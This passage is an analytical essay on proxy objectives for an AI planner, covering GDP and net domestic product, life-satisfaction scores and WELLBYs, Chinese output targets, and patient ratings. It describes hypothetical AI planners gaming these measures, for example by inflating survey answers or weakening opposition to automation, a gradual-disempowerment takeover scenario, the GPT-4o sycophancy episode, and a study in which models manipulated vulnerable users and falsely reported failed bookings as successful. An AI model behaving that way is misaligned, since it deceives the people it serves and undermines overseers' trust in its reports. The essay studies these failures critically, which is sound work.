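Free digital goods are harder to account for because they have no price. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) found that the median Facebook user would need to be paid about $48 to give up the service for a month. GDP includes the advertising that Facebook sells, but not this benefit to users. A planner could raise GDP by getting people to pay for maps and encyclopedias they now use for free.

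Many public services have no market price, so statisticians value them at what they cost to provide. A ministry can therefore add to GDP by hiring two clerks to do the work of one.

### Kuznets's warning and the 2025 revision

The first official US estimates of national income were made during the Great Depression. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which now publishes US GDP, recounts that the Senate asked for a report in 1932 because the government had too little data to plan its spending. The economist Simon Kuznets ran the study. His summary of the results, *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934), reported that the income paid out to individuals had fallen by 40 per cent in three years. Nobody had been able to see the size of the collapse that clearly before, and GDP is still very good for detecting this kind of disaster.

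Kuznets told Congress that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". His own measure was net of the equipment that production wore out, while GDP is gross and subtracts only the materials and services that firms use up. He also left out the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, about 2.7 billion dollars in 1930, because he doubted that owning a home was economic activity in the usual sense. Modern accounts include this rent. So what a planner increases when it raises GDP depends partly on what earlier statisticians found reasonable or practical to count.

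The international standard for these statistics is the System of National Accounts (SNA). The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the latest edition without a vote in June 2025 (*System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025). The UN Statistical Commission's *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023) contains the recommendations behind it. The main change relevant here is that growth in *net domestic product* (NDP) becomes the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, for use alongside GDP. NDP is GDP minus the wear on equipment and buildings and the depletion of natural resources. Singh (2025) notes that the 2008 rules did not count depletion as a cost of production. The new treatment will matter most in countries whose economies depend on natural resources.

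The revision also recommends that countries publish household income and wealth by decile, along with the median. Unpaid household work stays outside the main accounts, but Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) list it among the topics for new chapters on wellbeing and sustainability, which describe measures countries can publish next to GDP. The BEA already publishes such a measure of household work for the United States, and its *Research Spotlight* mentions policymakers who need to know the value of elder care that families provide.

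Other changes widen what counts as output. According to a UN summary, data collected and used in production becomes a produced asset, like a machine. The changes to data and marketing assets may affect GDP most, according to a background paper for the UN Statistical Commission. Under these rules, companies can add to GDP by spending more on collecting information about their customers, because that spending counts as investment whether or not the customers approve.

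### How closely GDP follows welfare

The best evidence in favour of GDP comes from an attempt to improve on it, Jones and Klenow's *Beyond GDP?* (a 2010 working paper, revised and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016). Jones and Klenow imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country. She doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor, how much she will work or how early she will die. They then ask what factor $\lambda$ would have to multiply her consumption in the United States to make her indifferent between living there and living in, say, France. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, they count French welfare as 90 per cent of the American level.

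In a simplified version of their model, the answer for country $i$ is

$$\log\lambda_i = \frac{e_i-e_{US}}{e_{US}}\,u_i \;+\; \log\frac{c_i}{c_{US}} \;+\; \big[v(\ell_i)-v(\ell_{US})\big] \;-\; \tfrac12\big(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_{US}^2\big).$$

The four terms cover life expectancy $e$, average consumption $c$, the value $v$ of time $\ell$ spent on leisure and home production, and inequality, measured by the variance $\sigma^2$ of log consumption. The factor $u_i$ is the utility of one year of life in country $i$. To set its scale, Jones and Klenow assume that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth 6 million dollars.

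They applied a fuller version to household surveys from 13 countries. Across these countries, the correlation between welfare and GDP per head, both in logarithms, is 0.98, but the median gap between the two is about 35 per cent. The table gives some of their results, with the United States at 100.

| Country | GDP per head | Welfare | Main reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 75.2 | 96.6 | Less inequality, shorter hours |
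| France | 67.2 | 91.8 | Longer lives, shorter hours, less inequality |
| Russia | 37.0 | 20.7 | Short lives, low share of output consumed |
| South Africa | 16.0 | 7.4 | Short lives, high inequality |
| China | 10.1 | 6.3 | Low share of output consumed, shorter lives |

The correlation can be high despite the large gaps because incomes in the sample differ by a factor of more than 64. Someone who knows only GDP per head can tell that people in France are better off than people in Malawi, but not that the average French person works 535 hours a year and the average American 877 (both averages include people who don't work).

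By this measure, welfare grew faster than income from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, averaging 3.1 per cent a year compared with 2.1 per cent, mostly because people were living longer. Anyone who wants to reject GDP as an objective has to account for the fact that it understated how fast life was improving over those decades.

There are two problems with using the 0.98 correlation to justify maximizing GDP. First, consumption is the largest part of GDP and is also central to the welfare measure, so some of the correlation is there by construction. Second, the welfare measure gives no direct value to freedom, public safety or the natural environment, and ignores illness that doesn't kill. *Air quality in welfare accounting* extends the measure to air pollution and finds that leaving pollution out can seriously overstate or understate a country's welfare.

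The more important problem is that the correlation compares countries whose incomes differ many times over, but a planner would be trying to raise one country's GDP by a few per cent a year. Gaps of 35 per cent are larger than any growth the planner is likely to achieve in five years, and it could raise GDP by reducing welfare on any of the dimensions that produce them.

Longer working hours are an easy case to calculate, because Jones and Klenow's utility function puts a price on them. In their model the burden of work rises with the square of the hours. Suppose a planner multiplies every American's working hours by $k$, and that output and consumption rise in proportion. Using their figures for the average and spread of US hours, the change in log welfare for a year of life is roughly

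$$\ln k - 0.41\,(k^2-1).$$

| Increase in hours and GDP | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| 10% | +1% |
| 25% | −1% |
| 50% | −10% |
| 100% | −41% |

The first few extra hours help because income tax discourages people from working as much as would be best for everyone together. This is a simple case of overoptimization, since GDP rises all the way down the table, even after longer hours stop improving welfare. The calculation also favours the planner, because it ignores that exhausted people would produce less per hour. In this model, most of the welfare gain from raising GDP through longer hours comes in the first 10 per cent.

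The same function would itself be a dangerous objective for dividing health spending between countries. It values a year of life by the consumption that goes with it, so a life expectancy of 50 in Malawi reduces measured welfare there by about 32 per cent, while a life expectancy of 61 in richer South Africa reduces it by about 43 per cent. Jones and Klenow recognize that this seems extreme for very poor countries, and their alternative version values the lost years at the American rate.

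### Pushing on output in China

Governments have sometimes pursued output much harder than they usually pursue GDP. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, China's leaders set extreme production targets for grain and steel. Local officials who wanted to look successful reported harvests that had never happened. The government first claimed about 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, and later cut the figure to about 200 million. The state based the amount of grain it took from the countryside on what it believed had been produced there, and a famine followed.

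Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, asked why some provinces took so much more grain than others. They compared provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, the rank just below. Full members had much more power and privilege, so alternates had more to gain from impressing the leadership. Excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher in provinces run by alternates, which corresponds to about 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people. They calculate that rank alone explains about 17 per cent of the excess death rate. If they are right, ordinary ambition caused much of the damage, and the officials responsible need not have been more fanatical than their colleagues.

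Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) studied the procurement system in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*. By their account, between 16.5 and 45 million people died, even though the countryside had enough food left on average to avoid a severe famine if people had shared it equally. They also found that death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years. They attribute this to a procurement rule that took larger shares from more productive regions and could not adjust when the harvest fell short.

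Suppose two regions under such a rule each need 100 units of grain to feed themselves. The state expects harvests of 300 and 150, so it plans to take 190 from the first and 40 from the second, leaving each with 110. Both harvests are 15 per cent lower than expected, at 255 and 127.5. If the state still takes what it planned, the first region keeps 65 and the second 87.5. Both regions starve, the more productive one worse, even though together they grew almost twice as much as they needed.

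The case resembles that of an AI planner, even though grain output is not GDP and few governments today are as free from criticism as Mao's was. The planners in Beijing acted on a number that the people supplying it had reasons to inflate, and the resulting error did the most harm to people who could not object. An AI planner that allocates food, power or credit based on reported output would need some way to detect a false report before acting on it.

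China's later record on growth is much better, and hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty. The party still promoted officials partly on output. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts if their provinces grew faster.

In *Pollution for Promotion* (2017), Ruixue Jia tested whether rewarding officials for growth increases pollution. When China's top leadership changed, some provincial governors gained a personal connection to one of the people in charge. Jia argues that a connection makes a good growth record worth more to a governor's career, so newly connected governors should push harder for growth, including by dirty means. Pollution did rise in their provinces. Comparing the same governor with and without a connection is more convincing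 than comparing fast-growing provinces with slow-growing ones.

The government also tried to repair the incentive by adding a constraint. From 2004 it gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded them damaged their chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found a sharp break in the reported deaths right at the ceiling, with suspiciously few provinces just above it. They take this as a sign of manipulation. Reported deaths did fall further where provinces passed the safety incentives down to city officials, so the ceilings may have saved lives as well as producing false figures. (Officials can falsify GDP too, and economists have used satellite images of night-time lights to check it.)

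### Ways for a planner to raise GDP

The childcare swap is worth only 40,000 dollars, but a planner with some control over taxes and benefits could repeat it across an economy. A tax credit for elder care provided by someone outside the family would move a great deal of unpaid work into GDP. So would a rule that made it harder to take leave from a job to look after a parent. The planner would not need to deceive anyone, and many of the measures would look like sensible employment policy. The pattern would show up as a rise in market output while the total amount of care, paid and unpaid, stayed flat or fell.

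Natural assets are another source of quick gains. Suppose an oilfield can produce $10 billion of oil in a year, using $2 billion of purchased materials and services. Pumping the oil adds $8 billion to GDP. If depletion is valued at $6 billion, NDP rises by at most $2 billion. A planner that maximizes this year's GDP would pump as fast as it could, whereas one that maximizes NDP would have much less reason to.

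So NDP is a better objective than GDP, but its deduction for depletion is an estimate. The IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) uses the extractive industry's profits as a proxy for depletion in its experimental figures. Under this method, a planner could raise NDP by having mining companies sell their ore cheaply to refineries, which would move profits out of the extractive industry and shrink the deduction without slowing extraction. The deduction also covers only resources that the accounts treat as assets, such as oil and minerals, so it would not stop a planner from polluting the air or making a neighbourhood noisy.

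Workers' health and schooling are safer, because output depends on them. But this protection lasts only while human labour is the cheapest way to produce things, and a planner might find that growth is fastest if it shifts output towards industries that need hardly any people.

### Growth without people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole economies could take that route without a planner. In their account, growth has mostly been good for people because the economy depends on them as workers and, since workers have wages, as customers, an arrangement nobody had to design. For over a century, around 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and around 70 per cent of GDP is consumer spending.

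AI could remove the need for people at the first step. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI systems may eventually do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply. Firms that kept people in charge would lose to firms that did not. Employers and workers would stop investing in skills they expected machines to replace, which would speed up the replacement. Wages would then shrink as a share of income, which would reduce people's power to decide what the economy produces.

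Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps because they own shares or receive a basic income, but most economic activity serves AI operations that have nothing to do with them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that is growing fast. GDP looks healthy in both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path from losing paid work to being unable to meet basic needs.

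Whether GDP could grow like this depends on accounting as well as technology. Electricity and computing that one firm buys from another to make its product are intermediate inputs, which add nothing to GDP by themselves. The final output has to go to households, the government, foreign buyers or investment, but investment alone is enough. For example, GDP could double from 100 to 200 while household consumption fell by 14 per cent, from 70 to 60, if most of the remaining output went into factories, power stations and data centres. New machines count as investment every year, even if they are used only to build more machines. Switching the objective to NDP would not solve this, because NDP deducts only wear and depletion, and the stock of machines would still be growing.

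The obvious objection is that people would notice and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, extends this to a general criticism of gradual scenarios, which he accuses of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. He argues that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* all make things worse, and that the paper leaves out the strikes, political movements and changes of attitude that would counteract them. Societies respond to what they expect from a technology as well as to its effects, so serious conflict might come well before AI systems could do most of the work. He expects the future to branch and reverse more than these scenarios allow.

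Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the profits on influencing politics and public opinion. They also expect states funded by taxes on AI profits to have less reason to listen to citizens whose work is no longer taxed. They concede that past societies often treated people terribly, but point out that those societies needed people and tended to collapse if they could not feed them.

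As a forecast, *Gradual Disempowerment* seems vulnerable to Jedlička's criticism, because it says little about how much resistance there would be or when it would come. The criticism is less reassuring if officials have instructed a planner to raise GDP. The planner would calculate that opposition to automation slows growth. It could then recommend ways to reduce that opposition, such as weakening unions or speeding up planning approval, and each recommendation would correctly follow the officials' instruction.

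A measure of what households receive would show the change much sooner. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2026) proposes supplementing GDP with a measure from the revised accounts, household disposable income adjusted to include state-provided services such as health care and schooling. In the example above, this figure could fall even as GDP doubled. A planner could still raise the total by enriching the owners of a few companies, so the median would be a better choice than the total.

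### AI investment in US GDP

The US accounts for 2025 and 2026 already show how hard it is to tell what a boom in AI investment contributes to growth. Estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 ranged from 92 per cent to "basically zero", the view of economists at Goldman Sachs, though all were based on much the same official data. According to The Spokesman-Review, most of the disagreement is about imports. Computer equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from Asia. If a company spends 100 million dollars on a data centre, including 75 million on imported equipment, investment rises by 100 million and GDP by 25 million.

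Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis co-wrote an analysis that attributed 39 per cent of GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending. She stands by the estimate but says it is probably the upper limit, because it included software, computers and research unrelated to AI. The analyst Joseph Politano excluded imports and estimated that AI contributed 0.2 of the 2.2 percentage points of growth.

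Greg Ip reports in the Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* that GDP grew at an annual rate of 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The economist Ernie Tedeschi estimates that computer spending contributed 1.7 points of that before subtracting imports and 0.4 points after. The total is 2 per cent either way, but a planner would draw different conclusions about how to raise it. A system trained on the gross figures would overestimate the effect of buying computers by a factor of about four, and might wrongly recommend subsidies for data centres.

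GDP does not deduct depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages. If a company replaces its chips every five years, GDP includes the cost of every replacement, while net domestic product (NDP) also deducts the value the old chips lose. A planner that maximizes GDP therefore has no reason to prefer equipment that lasts.

In the same quarter, inflation-adjusted total pay shrank at an annual rate of 0.5 per cent while GDP grew, and Ip reports that labour's share of business output fell to 54.1 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. This may be a sign that growth is already detaching from people, but one quarter in the middle of an investment boom is weak evidence for a long-term trend. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on the labour market so far appear small and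 somewhat mixed, and they expect most of the transition to come later.

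## Life satisfaction as the objective

GDP can rise without anyone feeling better off. Life-satisfaction surveys address this by asking people how their lives are going. Britain has official guidance for converting the answers into monetary values, which makes life satisfaction one of the easier welfare measures to give a planner as an objective.

### The question and its price

The standard British question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked a large national sample this question since 2011, along with questions about whether life feels worthwhile and how happy and anxious people felt the day before.

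HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) bases a unit of value, the *WELLBY*, on the first question. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, and the Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial finds that a policy raises satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit to each participant is £2,600 a year. According to the *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, the lower end of the range fits the value officials already placed on a year of healthy life, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for more satisfaction.

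The Treasury does not appear to have replaced the £13,000 figure since. *The Green Book (2026)*, the current edition of the UK government's guidance on judging spending proposals, keeps the WELLBY and refers readers to the wellbeing guidance for its value. A briefing from the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics uses £15,920, which is probably the £13,000 adjusted for inflation.

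Officials can also rank policies by cost per WELLBY. In one of the Treasury's invented examples, a £2,000 support programme raises patients' satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over a year, at about £3,200 per WELLBY. A £550 programme raises it by 0.55 points, at £1,000 per WELLBY. The guidance allows this ranking only where wellbeing captures all the important outcomes. The Green Book also warns officials against choosing on a single summary figure, which is what an AI system instructed to maximize WELLBYs would do.

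### The case for asking people

Life satisfaction responds to things that have no price, such as loneliness and chronic pain, and measures their effects in the same unit as the effects of income. It also diverges from GDP when GDP misses something. The ONS reports that average life satisfaction in the UK roughly followed GDP per head before the pandemic. GDP per head has since recovered, but satisfaction is still below its earlier peak. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) puts the fall since 2019 at 0.2 points. That is a large fall for a national average, given that the life satisfaction of someone who loses a job or a spouse falls by about 0.7 points.

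The answers also predict what people do. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) cites earlier work by Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald on satisfaction with jobs, housing and health. People who reported lower satisfaction were more likely to quit later, and the relationship was nearly linear. The World Wellbeing Movement finds, in British data from 1996 to 2025, that higher wellbeing goes with higher turnout and more votes for the governing party. Both patterns would be hard to explain if people picked numbers carelessly.

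But people gave these answers when hardly anyone had a reason to influence what they said. The pattern could break down if a planner used the answers as its objective, as happened with the monetary targets that Goodhart described.

### Whether the answers can be averaged

Life satisfaction scores are *ordinal*, meaning that a higher number indicates more satisfaction, but the distance between two numbers could be anything. An average nevertheless treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9.

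Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in a second town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9. The second town has the higher average, 6.5. But if answers of 4, 6 and 9 correspond to 4, 8 and 9 units of satisfaction, the first town's true average is 8 and the second's is still 6.5. The ranking reverses, even though higher answers still mean more satisfaction.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem affects nearly all comparisons of average happiness between groups. They add that people who give the same answer may still differ in how happy they are. They think the data alone could settle a ranking only under conditions that are unlikely ever to hold. Using transformations they consider plausible, they reverse the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research. In an earlier version of the paper, they examine an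 American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Its estimated effect on happiness reverses when happiness is assumed to follow a log-normal distribution instead of a normal one.

Stretching the scale can't reverse a comparison between two groups if, at every number on the scale, the same group has the larger share of people who answered that number or lower. That group comes out less satisfied however the steps are spaced. The two towns don't meet this condition, because the second town has the larger share answering 4 or lower (half, against none), while the first has the larger share answering 6 or lower.

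Kaiser and Lepinteur reply that a reversal can be possible without being likely. They measure how uneven the steps are by

$$C = \frac{\text{SD of the gaps between adjacent answers}}{\text{largest possible SD of those gaps}},$$

where SD is the standard deviation. $C$ is 0 when all the steps are equal, and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. They then asked 1,127 people in the US and the UK to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line according to how they had understood the scale. The average $C$, after checks for attention and effort, was 0.17. About 36 per cent of the people who passed the checks wanted the steps to be exactly equal.

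People may not know how they use a scale, so it helps that other methods gave similar results. In one of these, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, which let Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate the steps without asking anyone about them. That gave about 0.14. (The method assumes that people treat a scale for height much as they treat a scale for life satisfaction.)

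They used this benchmark to re-examine more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published economics papers. Some transformation could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of the estimates, but only about 25 per cent if $C$ had to stay within the 0.15 to 0.20 that people's answers suggest. Such reversals were almost non-existent among the main results that were originally statistically significant. Scales for trust and attitudes to risk, which economists use with little objection, were at least as vulnerable.

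Bond and Lang seem right about what the data can prove but too pessimistic about which findings are reasonable to believe. If a well-run study finds that unemployment makes people less satisfied, uneven steps between the points on the satisfaction scale are very unlikely to explain the result.

That is less reassuring for someone building a planner, because a planner's choices depend on how *much* each thing matters. Even a $C$ of 0.2 allows half the steps on the scale to be four times as large as the other half. Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the effects of unemployment and income in the nine papers that included both. Within the plausible range, one person's unemployment is on average as bad as a fall of between 2 and 5 units in the logarithm of household income. So getting one person out of unemployment could be worth the same as a 10 per cent rise in income for anywhere from about 20 to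 about 50 households. With the same survey data, a planner could choose either a job scheme or a tax cut, depending on which value in that range it used.

Weak findings were even less robust. About 85 per cent of the main results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under some plausible transformation. A planner that compares thousands of policies with small effects will rely on many such findings.

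### People who use the scale differently

Even if the steps on the scale are equal, one person's 7 may be another person's 5. Some people place their answers higher on the scale, and some spread them more widely. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues tested for these differences with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone, so any gap between two people's ratings must come from how they use the scale. Among about 3,350 workers on an online task platform, differences in scale use were substantial and correlated with demographic characteristics.

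The World Wellbeing Movement (2026) puts average life satisfaction at 7.81 in Northern Ireland and 7.41 in London. A planner that gave more money to places with lower satisfaction would favour London over Northern Ireland. Some of the 0.4-point gap could be real and some could come from differences in how people in each place answer the question, and the averages can't separate the two.

Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few prominent values on the scale. Less educated people are more likely to do this. Correcting for it helps explain the old puzzle of why education appears to do little for life satisfaction, or even to reduce it, once researchers adjust for income. The same problem has also led researchers to underestimate the effect of income. A planner that learned from uncorrected data would probably spend too little on schools, even if no one had manipulated the data.

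Researchers have proposed several ways to correct for differences in how people use the satisfaction scale. One is to have people rate the lives of invented characters, then use these ratings to adjust their answers about themselves. Another uses people's memories of how satisfied they were in the past. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that researchers can learn about causal effects without this extra information, as long as the differences in scale use are unrelated to the cause being studied. A randomized trial of a housing subsidy would normally meet this condition.

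A planner's policy can change how people use the life satisfaction scale. Suppose the policy includes lessons in gratitude, and these change what pupils mean by a score of 7. Random assignment makes the groups likely to use the scale in the same way before the lessons, but not afterwards. A trial would then record the change in meaning as a gain in satisfaction. Calibration questions could detect some of this, as long as the lessons didn't also affect how pupils answered them.

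### Adaptation to deprivation

Amartya Sen objects that people who have long lived with hardship may adjust their hopes to what seems possible and come to be satisfied with very little. This objection would remain even if everyone used the scale perfectly. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen describes a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Sen saw no reason to think the widows were healthier. They had learned to expect less, and probably did not think of their own health as something to complain about.

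It matters whether the widows' feelings had adapted or only their descriptions of them. If they felt as bad as the widowers but described it more mildly, the survey was inaccurate, and better questions might help. If they really did feel content, a hedonist has to count that as good. Sen denies that such contentment makes up for poor health, and most objective list theorists would agree.

There is good evidence that people don't adapt to everything. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi followed people in Germany from 1985 to 2012. Satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. But poor people in Germany live among others who are much better off, and many remember being better off themselves, whereas the people in Sen's examples have never seen anyone like them live differently.

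An AI planner that maximizes life satisfaction would probably gain little by making people poorer and waiting for them to adapt. It might do better by limiting comparisons, for example by reducing news coverage of how people live elsewhere or by having schools prepare children from poor areas for modest careers. Satisfaction might really rise, and a survey conducted honestly would record the increase.

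### A question that misweights what people value

The economists Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball support collecting data on life satisfaction but think it is not yet ready to compete with traditional economic indicators. They give one of their reasons in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a passage that they cut from a paper and that Kimball published on his blog.

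The argument starts from a choice experiment that three of the four authors ran with Alex Rees-Jones. They found that people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to think it would make them happier or more satisfied with life. If people choose what they value, the satisfaction question gives income too little weight. The authors suspect that GDP gives it too much. The satisfaction question may also give too little weight to the future and to the welfare of people in other countries.

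This need not matter while people only monitor life satisfaction. But a government that maximizes it on a limited budget will look for policies that raise satisfaction relative to everything else people care about, and will spend too little on education, foreign aid or basic income support. The link between satisfaction and welfare then weakens over time, even if the government means well and people answer honestly.

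A small model shows how this happens. Suppose a planner divides a fixed budget between consumption and social life, and that each has diminishing returns:

$$\text{welfare} = 0.5\ln x + 0.5\ln y, \qquad \text{score} = 0.25\ln x + 0.75\ln y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the shares of the budget spent on consumption and on social life. The satisfaction score includes both goods and only gets the weights wrong. The table converts the two formulas into the equivalent share of the budget, with the best possible result at 100.

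| Share spent on consumption | Satisfaction score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 80 |
| 50% | 88 | 100 |
| 25% | 100 | 87 |

A country that has paid too much attention to GDP might start in the top row of the table. The planner does a lot of good at first, so a government would have every reason to trust it. Welfare peaks when the score reaches 88, and raising the score further makes people worse off. As with Neth's planner, whether people end up better off overall depends on where they started.

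One could object that the survey is a better guide than people's choices. People may overestimate what a higher salary will do for them, in which case a measure that gives income less weight is an improvement. The four economists answer that the gap between choices and predicted satisfaction is systematic and persists in conditions where other explanations are less plausible. Choosing the higher salary might also be a considered judgement. A parent might take a duller job to pay for a child's education, knowing that she will enjoy life less. The economists' preferred remedy combines many survey questions, weighted by people's stated preferences.

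A planner can do damage before this dispute is resolved. The paper's standard for a safe target is that the measure can never go up while overall wellbeing goes down. Life satisfaction would meet that standard only if people's answers to the satisfaction question gave the correct weight to everything a planner can influence, and nobody claims they do.

### Raising the answers directly

Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, economists who helped establish happiness research, warn against maximizing measured happiness in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007). Governments judged by a happiness figure have an incentive to manipulate it. Citizens who know that their answers affect policy also have a reason to misreport them, for example by understating their happiness to get a road repaired. Frey and Stutzer conclude that happiness research should inform political debate rather than give governments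 a quantity to maximize.

The WELLBY's fixed price makes it easy to see how strong the temptation would be. Suppose a planner runs a campaign that encourages people to "look on the bright side" when they answer surveys. It moves the answers of 50 million adults by 0.1 point for a year and changes nothing else in their lives. The benefit on paper is

$$50{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1 = 5{,}000{,}000 \text{ WELLBYs},$$

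which is worth £65 billion at £13,000 each.

For comparison, the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* describes a 2022 estimate that bringing the least satisfied quarter of places in the UK up to the national average would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion. The campaign would score about as well as ending a large part of the country's regional inequality. If it cost £50 million, it would produce WELLBYs at £10 each, a hundredth of the cost under the better of the Treasury's two programmes for patients.

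A shift of 0.1 points is not hard to produce. Angus Deaton found in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012) that when interviewers asked Americans about politics first, people rated their lives about 0.6 points lower on a similar 0 to 10 scale. A planner that can influence the questionnaire could therefore raise the score more by moving one such question than by running most social programmes. It could also change who answers or how they answer, or submit answers written by AI. A large survey would easily detect a rise of 0.1, but the answers alone would not show what caused it.

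Officials would probably notice a campaign that told people which number to give. They would find it harder to object to one that taught optimism, because optimism may improve people's lives. If it does, some of the 0.1 would be genuine, and evaluators would have to work out how much.

### When hospitals were paid for ratings

Patient satisfaction has been a target for American hospitals since October 2012, when Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, began adjusting their payments partly according to a survey of their patients. Medicare initially withheld 1 per cent of a hospital's basic payments and let the hospital earn the money back through good performance. Patients' experience made up 30 per cent of the performance score.

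The survey asked how often staff had done everything they could to help with pain. Many doctors complained that this pushed them towards prescribing opioids during an epidemic of addiction. In 2016 the agency that runs Medicare decided to remove the pain questions from the payment formula. It said that it knew of no studies linking scores on those questions to opioid prescribing, and that it was acting to remove any perceived pressure on doctors.

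The evidence that ratings changed prescribing is weaker than the complaints suggest. Zgierska, Rabago and Miller surveyed 155 doctors for *Impact of Patient Satisfaction Ratings on Physicians and Clinical Care* (2014). Almost half believed that pressure for better scores led to inappropriate care, including unnecessary prescriptions for opioids and antibiotics. The sample was small, though, and doctors who resented the ratings had more reason to take part.

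Studies disagree about whether patients' satisfaction depends on getting pain medication. Schwartz and colleagues (2014) found no association between satisfaction and receiving painkillers, including opioids, among about 4,700 patients who returned surveys after visiting two emergency departments. Jerant and colleagues (2018), who studied family doctors, found that patients whose request for pain medication was refused rated the doctor about 11 percentile points lower. The second result would give a doctor who wanted higher ratings a reason to grant such requests, while the first would give no reason to prescribe more. The results may differ because the second study looked at refusals, and most patients who get no opioids never asked for any.

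None of these studies compares prescribing with and without the payment rule. The timing also makes a large effect less likely, because opioid prescribing in the United States had been rising since the 1990s and peaked in about 2012, just as the payments began, although hospitals' scores had been public since 2008. The incentive was also small, since all the patient-experience questions together determined roughly 0.3 per cent of basic payments.

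The evidence is mixed on whether satisfied patients get better care. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) followed a national sample of more than 50,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter spent more on health care and had a 26 per cent higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustment for health and other characteristics. This may be partly because seriously ill people see their doctors more and value them more, a difference that statistical adjustment rarely removes completely. Boulding and colleagues (2011) found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had *lower* rates of readmission. Ratings seem to reflect both the quality of care and whether patients got what they asked for. The payment scheme was too weak to show what happens when providers have a strong incentive to raise them.

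### AI systems trained on approval

Developers have optimized more strongly for approval in chatbots. They commonly train a language model on people's judgements of its answers, either directly or through a reward model. This makes approval the objective, and one known result is *sycophancy*, in which a model flatters or agrees with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

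On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas and endorsed people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

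The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good results. The comparison test measured approval, so it was bound to favour a model that was better at getting approval. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis of an update that combined several changes, and it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

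Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and trip bookings. The models learned to encourage harmful habits that a user wanted to continue, and to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else.

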